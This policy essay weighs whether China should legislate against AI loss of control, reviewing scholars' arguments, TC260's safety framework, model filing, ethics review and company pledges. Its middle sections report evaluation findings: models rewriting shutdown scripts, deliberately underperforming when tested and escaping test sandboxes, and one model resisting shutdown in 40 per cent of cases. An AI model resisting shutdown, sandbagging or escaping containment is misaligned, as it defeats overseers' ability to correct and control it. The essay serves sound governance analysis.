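In the podcast *Agile Governance* (2026), Xue told the host, Kaiser Kuo, that regulators normally study a problem thoroughly, consult experts and affected groups, and try to leave no gaps, but that AI has changed by the time they finish. Xue proposes "agile governance", in which officials accept that their rules will be incomplete, issue them quickly and stop treating companies as the enemy. This approach is in tension with Xue's warnings about loss of control. Quick, imperfect rules work when a regulator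 can fix mistakes later, but Xue also says that one kind of AI development must never happen.

Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS reached a similar conclusion from experience with existing rules. In the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi said China should keep passing targeted rules first and write a unified law when the time is right. Zhi argued that industries use AI so differently that a law covering all of them could end up as vague principles. Court cases and local experiments would meanwhile supply material for a better national law. Zhi said that before writing that law, legislators should understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how existing rules are working.

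These conditions suit a law on liability or data better than one on loss of control, because legislators would learn little about a model that copies itself during training from experience with AI in hospitals and banks. The first condition is also very hard to meet, since even developers cannot fully explain how their models behave. Zhi didn't mention loss of control in the interview and may not have had it in mind.

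Zhang's version of gradualism leaves more room for rules on loss of control. In two essays in 2025, Zhang argued that AI calls for updates across the whole legal system rather than a rush to pass one new law, according to AI Safety in China. Legislators could add AI to statutes they were already revising, issue small, targeted regulations, and build towards a comprehensive law later. This plan is sensible for self-driving cars, because a traffic law already exists. No equivalent statute covers frontier models in training, although a targeted State Council regulation could fill some of the gap.

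The April articles objected that a law would be too rigid, while Zhi worried that it would be too vague. Chen Kun's plan is meant to avoid both problems by combining a short basic law with separate statutes on risk, the promotion of innovation and the use of AI by public bodies. Legislators could then put frontier duties in the risk statute and amend it without reopening the other laws. The plan's weakness is political. If legislators drafted the basic law first, as the Nanjing group did, they could pass the principles and leave the risk statute for years.

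Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, gave Legal Daily another way to make a law last, without repeating Zhi's argument for sector rules first. Dai wanted legislation to concentrate on a top-level framework that sets out the values everyone in the industry must respect, who decides which questions, and by what procedure. The law should also leave companies room for trial and error within "clear safety red lines", in the English wording of China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Dai did not say what the red lines were, but a statute that names the body able to stop a dangerous model and leaves the tests to lower-ranking rules would fit this description and go out of date slowly.

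Officials seem to be moving towards a general law. In April 2026 Wang Hongyu, who works in the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, favoured what MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) called a tailored approach. The state planning agency promised in November to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, which suggests that the government does not share the April articles' view that such a law is inadvisable. According to Caixin, the agency also said it would systematically sum up China's experience of governing AI, which comes close to Zhi's third condition.

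### What it would cost Chinese developers

Zhi told Legal Daily that the law should put innovation first, remove obstacles to development and tolerate honest mistakes. Many officials would agree. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but that their immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. They also found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network through which Xue, Yao and others represent China abroad, imposed no binding safety requirements on developers at home.

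Europe is the usual cautionary example, and Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, notes the criticism that the EU's strict grading of AI risks makes it harder for small and medium-sized firms to innovate. Wang, a legal scholar at CASS, still wants a dedicated AI law, partly because China's scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. A single law could save companies some work, depending on how many existing rules it replaced.

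A duty confined to frontier models would burden small firms less, because few can afford to train one. For large developers, the main drawback might be delay. Under the CASS draft, a permit decision could take up to 55 days, and Xue told Kuo that new frontier models now appear every month or two, and sometimes within weeks. A developer could lose its lead while it waited. Legislators could shorten the wait by requiring a test and a report, with approval needed only for models that show dangerous behaviour.

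Open-weight models are harder to accommodate, because a serious check has to come before anyone can download them. Zhang has moved some way towards accepting conditions on openness. The CUPL draft excluded free and open-source AI altogether, but in a May 2025 essay Zhang and He Jiaxin proposed exempting open-source developers from liability only if they made no money from the model, published risk assessments and built in safeguards. AI Safety in China pointed out that some of the proposed duties, such as monitoring how people use a model or repairing it after release, may be impossible. The proposal also mainly concerns misuse and would not require developers to show that their models stay under control.

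### Whether softer rules are enough

Zhi believes that China already has the beginnings of a system covering AI risks at every stage, and that regulators can keep AI safe by making full use of existing laws, safety assessments and filing. Zhou disagrees, because low-level rules lack authority and ministries coordinate badly. Zhi's argument is more convincing for chatbots already on the market, since companies do file with the CAC and test for banned content. But existing rules require much less of companies before a model leaves the laboratory, so Zhou's objection is stronger there.

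Regulators may prefer non-binding guidance anyway. In 2025 Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was using TC260's framework to keep its influence. It also said that academic debates had little effect on policy. If this is right, a better legal argument from Zhou or Zhi may matter less than whether the CAC thinks its guidance is working.

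China doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. Regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", Zhang said in an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). This works only if companies look for dangerous behaviour and report it, and a company about to launch a model has commercial reasons to avoid both.

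## Whether standards and company pledges can do the work of a law

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has named loss of control in its guidance since September 2024, and each yearly version has treated the danger as less remote. A statute might add little if regulators turned this guidance into tests that companies must pass and companies ran them honestly. Regulators have mostly not made such tests mandatory, though companies have started testing, unevenly.

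### How loss of control entered official documents

The guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures that TC260 writes under the CAC's direction. Version 1.0 gave frontier risks substantial space, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0 also made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) highlights that version's remedies, which include circuit breakers and "one-click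 control" for extreme situations.

Both earlier versions described loss of control as a future possibility. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, describes warning signs that have already appeared. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It lists this behaviour among the technical faults of models, alongside made-up answers and weak defences against attack.

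In the preface, TC260 also writes that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, as models optimise themselves and recursively improve, and that people need to watch whether this could outpace their ability to predict and control it. Unlike the red lines that Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed in 2024, the preface doesn't propose a limit.

TC260 wants officials to grade an AI system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, and then to match the safeguards to the grade. A very capable model could get a high grade for its intelligence before it has many users, but only if officials don't require all three factors to be high.

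The framework is not legally binding. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A company that ignored it might have trouble with its regulator without having broken any rule. But TC260 does not offer the framework as a substitute for law, since one of the framework's principles calls for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI always under human control.

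Most of that list goes back to an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials. Xi Jinping told them that China should speed up work on AI laws and build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China called this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. However, the official summary didn't mention any particular kind of AI, and the guest lecturer was a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public.

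Xi was more explicit at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, where he urged governments to refine measures "to forestall loss of control". His list of measures began with laws and regulations, and TC260 repeated the list two months later. The passage appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that collects statements suggesting Beijing is willing to cooperate. Neither the study session nor the speech puts a duty on any company, but both show ministries what the leadership wants, and TC260 evidently took note.

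In an essay published in September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named six main AI risks, including a threat to the political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists political rumours, cyberattacks and foreign spies who use AI to collect data among the risks, but not a model that escapes control. The essay has no legal force, but in it Chen called for a platform to monitor AI risks and for faster work on specific laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. A law on research could cover models that the current measures on generative AI exempt, even if Chen wants it for reasons other than loss of control.

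### Powers that regulators already have

Model filing is the strongest existing tool, because a company must file before it opens an influential chatbot to the public. The company must produce documents on its training data, its labelling rules and its plans for monitoring the model, and then show that the model passes tests for the 31 risks in the national standard. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), James Zhang of Tsinghua University, Kodama and colleagues proposed extending model filing to catastrophic risks.

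James Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy to the documents. In it, the company would name several dangerous capabilities that its model does not yet have and commit to extra safeguards if a later model reaches them. The tests would also cover catastrophic risks, perhaps using the evaluations that the Shanghai AI Lab already runs. Either the company or the regulator could set the thresholds.

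This plan would be fairly quick, since TC260 could write the new requirements into a standard. It would also give large developers a strong reason to comply, because they would lose far more from being shut out of the Chinese market than from the small fines in ministry rules. But companies file only when they are ready to offer a service, so the plan would not cover models still in training or internal use, or open weights that a developer publishes without running a service. The CAC might also have a weak legal basis for refusing a filing because a model copied itself, since ministries can't create licences and its measures were not written to address that danger.

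The proposal itself argues that a statute would give these duties a firmer basis. Voluntary policies can also be weakened by the companies that wrote them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic, the American developer that published the first frontier safety policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

Ethics review begins earlier than filing. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, an institution's own ethics committee reviews sensitive research before it starts. Outside experts then review certain projects again, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people could get hurt. New measures in 2026 specifically cover AI ethics review. A committee could in principle stop a risky training run, which the filing system cannot do, but the company's own committee makes the first decision and must consider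 much besides loss of control. Zhou Hui's group wanted to put part of this into statute. According to AI Safety in China, version 3.0 of the CASS draft would require public bodies that research, provide or use AI to set up ethics reviews, and would encourage outside organisations to review the work of small firms.

TC260's emergency response guidelines, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and set out steps for preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, but AI Safety in China noted that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. James Zhang and colleagues suggest how regulators could adapt the same four stages to a model that copies itself. Cloud companies would watch their servers for signs of unauthorised copies and cut off the hardware if they found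 any. Because the guidelines are only advice, they do not oblige cloud companies to do this.

In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies came closer to addressing loss of control when they issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times.

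Chinese regulators have shown that they can act quickly without a statute. Early in 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency centre warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete emails or production data, and central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. This is the best evidence that measures short of a law can work, but the software was already in use, and in organisations that the state can instruct directly. Neither would be true of a model in training at a private laboratory.

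TC260 plans to fill some of these gaps. In January 2025 it published a draft map of 24 existing and future standards, with loss of control among the planned subjects. One of the standards was a guide to building safety guardrails, but it was unclear whether anybody was drafting it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

### What companies have promised and done

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu (Z.ai), signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to fund safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, be more open to outside oversight and study the safety of agents. The AI Industry Alliance launched the commitments, and CAICT, which works closely with the alliance, asked signatories to report what they had done by the following March. Concordia AI saw this as a sign of serious intent but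 pointed out that the commitments have no binding enforcement. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish their safety frameworks, and neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. None of the three had published a framework when James Zhang and colleagues checked. They count eight of the 20 signatories worldwide, not all of them Chinese, as having broken the same promise. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote a framework for developers to copy. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release, including some for loss of control.

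Companies have been more willing to describe their methods than to say when they would stop. Alibaba published a detailed account of its testing in April 2025, but AI Safety in China found no discussion of catastrophic risks in it. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the US non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI developers, Zhipu later shared more about how it assesses risk. Its reviewers still found that companies' disclosures, including those of Western developers, left out important risks. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from their risk evaluations.

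Companies took further steps in the autumn of 2026. ByteDance created a safety department, Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A staged release could help a great deal with an open-weight model, provided the company withholds the weights until the last stage. Moonshot had reason to act, because in August its Kimi K3 model had got around a British AI Security Institute sandbox, a sealed test environment. But restrictions on cyberattacks mainly stop users from misusing a model, and would not necessarily stop a model from breaking out by itself.

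DeepSeek has changed the most. By 2025 it had reportedly tested its models for self-replication but kept the results private. In July 2026 it was one of three companies to get a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, then put his name to a paper warning that agents can behave in an "untrustworthy" way. In November, Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the tests or the findings.

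According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the model has only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of relevant cases. With extra guardrails, the rate fell to 12 per cent. The higher figure matters more for an open-weight model, because people who download it can run it without the guardrails. Concordia AI also warned that the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, including in the shutdown tests, so neither figure reliably predicts what it would do in ordinary use.

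A serious voluntary system might look like this, with an outside tester and unflattering results made public. The case also shows the limits of such a system, because DeepSeek chose to commission the tests and no rule sets out what a developer must do when its model resists shutdown two times in five.

Concordia AI compares developers more regularly through its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which uses benchmarks and simulated attacks. It covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the index for loss of control was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. The May 2026 finding that safety against loss of control had stagnated while misuse safeguards improved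 also came from the monitor. The August update, which reported the severalfold rise in the risk indices, also found that several models had crossed a key threshold. It came weeks after Concordia AI launched a second version of the monitor on 19 July, so some of the jump may come from changes to the tests. The stagnation is more worrying for anyone who relies on pledges, since developers evidently can improve safeguards when they try. But the monitor also covers American companies, so it doesn't show that Chinese pledges in particular have failed.

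Companies have said little in public about whether they want a law on loss of control. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). The DeepSeek results make his doubt hard to accept, at least for resistance to shutdown. Employees of DeepSeek and Alibaba co-wrote the 2025 article in *Science* that called for a single AI law, but they wanted it to make the existing rules clearer and more consistent, which is different from asking for new duties on frontier models.

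Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng Yi co-led. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping a way to shut the system down. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The contributors did not commit their employers to the report's recommendations. MiniMax had already promised at Seoul to set thresholds, but the December 2024 commitments, which Alibaba and Huawei signed, put less emphasis on thresholds.

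### How Western analysts read the record

Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, regard the Safety Governance Framework as a real guide to domestic policy. They point out that version 1.0 led to a plan for standards within four months, and that TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN meetings a week later. Ten days after the release, TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They also think Chinese policy advisers hope that standards and evaluations will make burdensome new regulation unnecessary.

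Their argument is persuasive about the framework's audience but less so about loss of control. The standards they cite as finished cover the labelling of AI-generated content, which regulators already cared about. TC260's drafters removed self-replication from the main standard on generative AI while writing it.

Thorbecke, however, argues that the English edition of version 3.0 was clearly aimed at Western readers. But TC260 also published versions 1.0 and 2.0 in English, and it issued version 3.0 at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). This makes it more likely that version 3.0 was aimed at a domestic audience, though it could have been meant for both.

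Just after Xi's visit to Washington in September, Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, compared Xi's call for human control with the foreign ministry's dismissal of American proposals to slow down as "fearmongering" (*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Beijing's position is consistent if it wants safeguards that don't make it lose ground in the race. A duty to test models would fit that aim better than a pause.

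Some Americans doubt that Beijing means even this much. Hart, an analyst interviewed for Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), said China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. These are good reasons to discount summit speeches, but they matter less for domestic rules, which Beijing can write and enforce without trusting Washington. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* took a middle view, saying that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but officials "haven't made up their mind".

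Chen's essay supports another suspicion, that "control" in Chinese policy mainly means political control. Concern about political control can go together with concern about loss of human control because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. But the two concerns compete for regulators' attention, and political content has had priority so far. The tests that chatbots must pass cover it but not resistance to shutdown.
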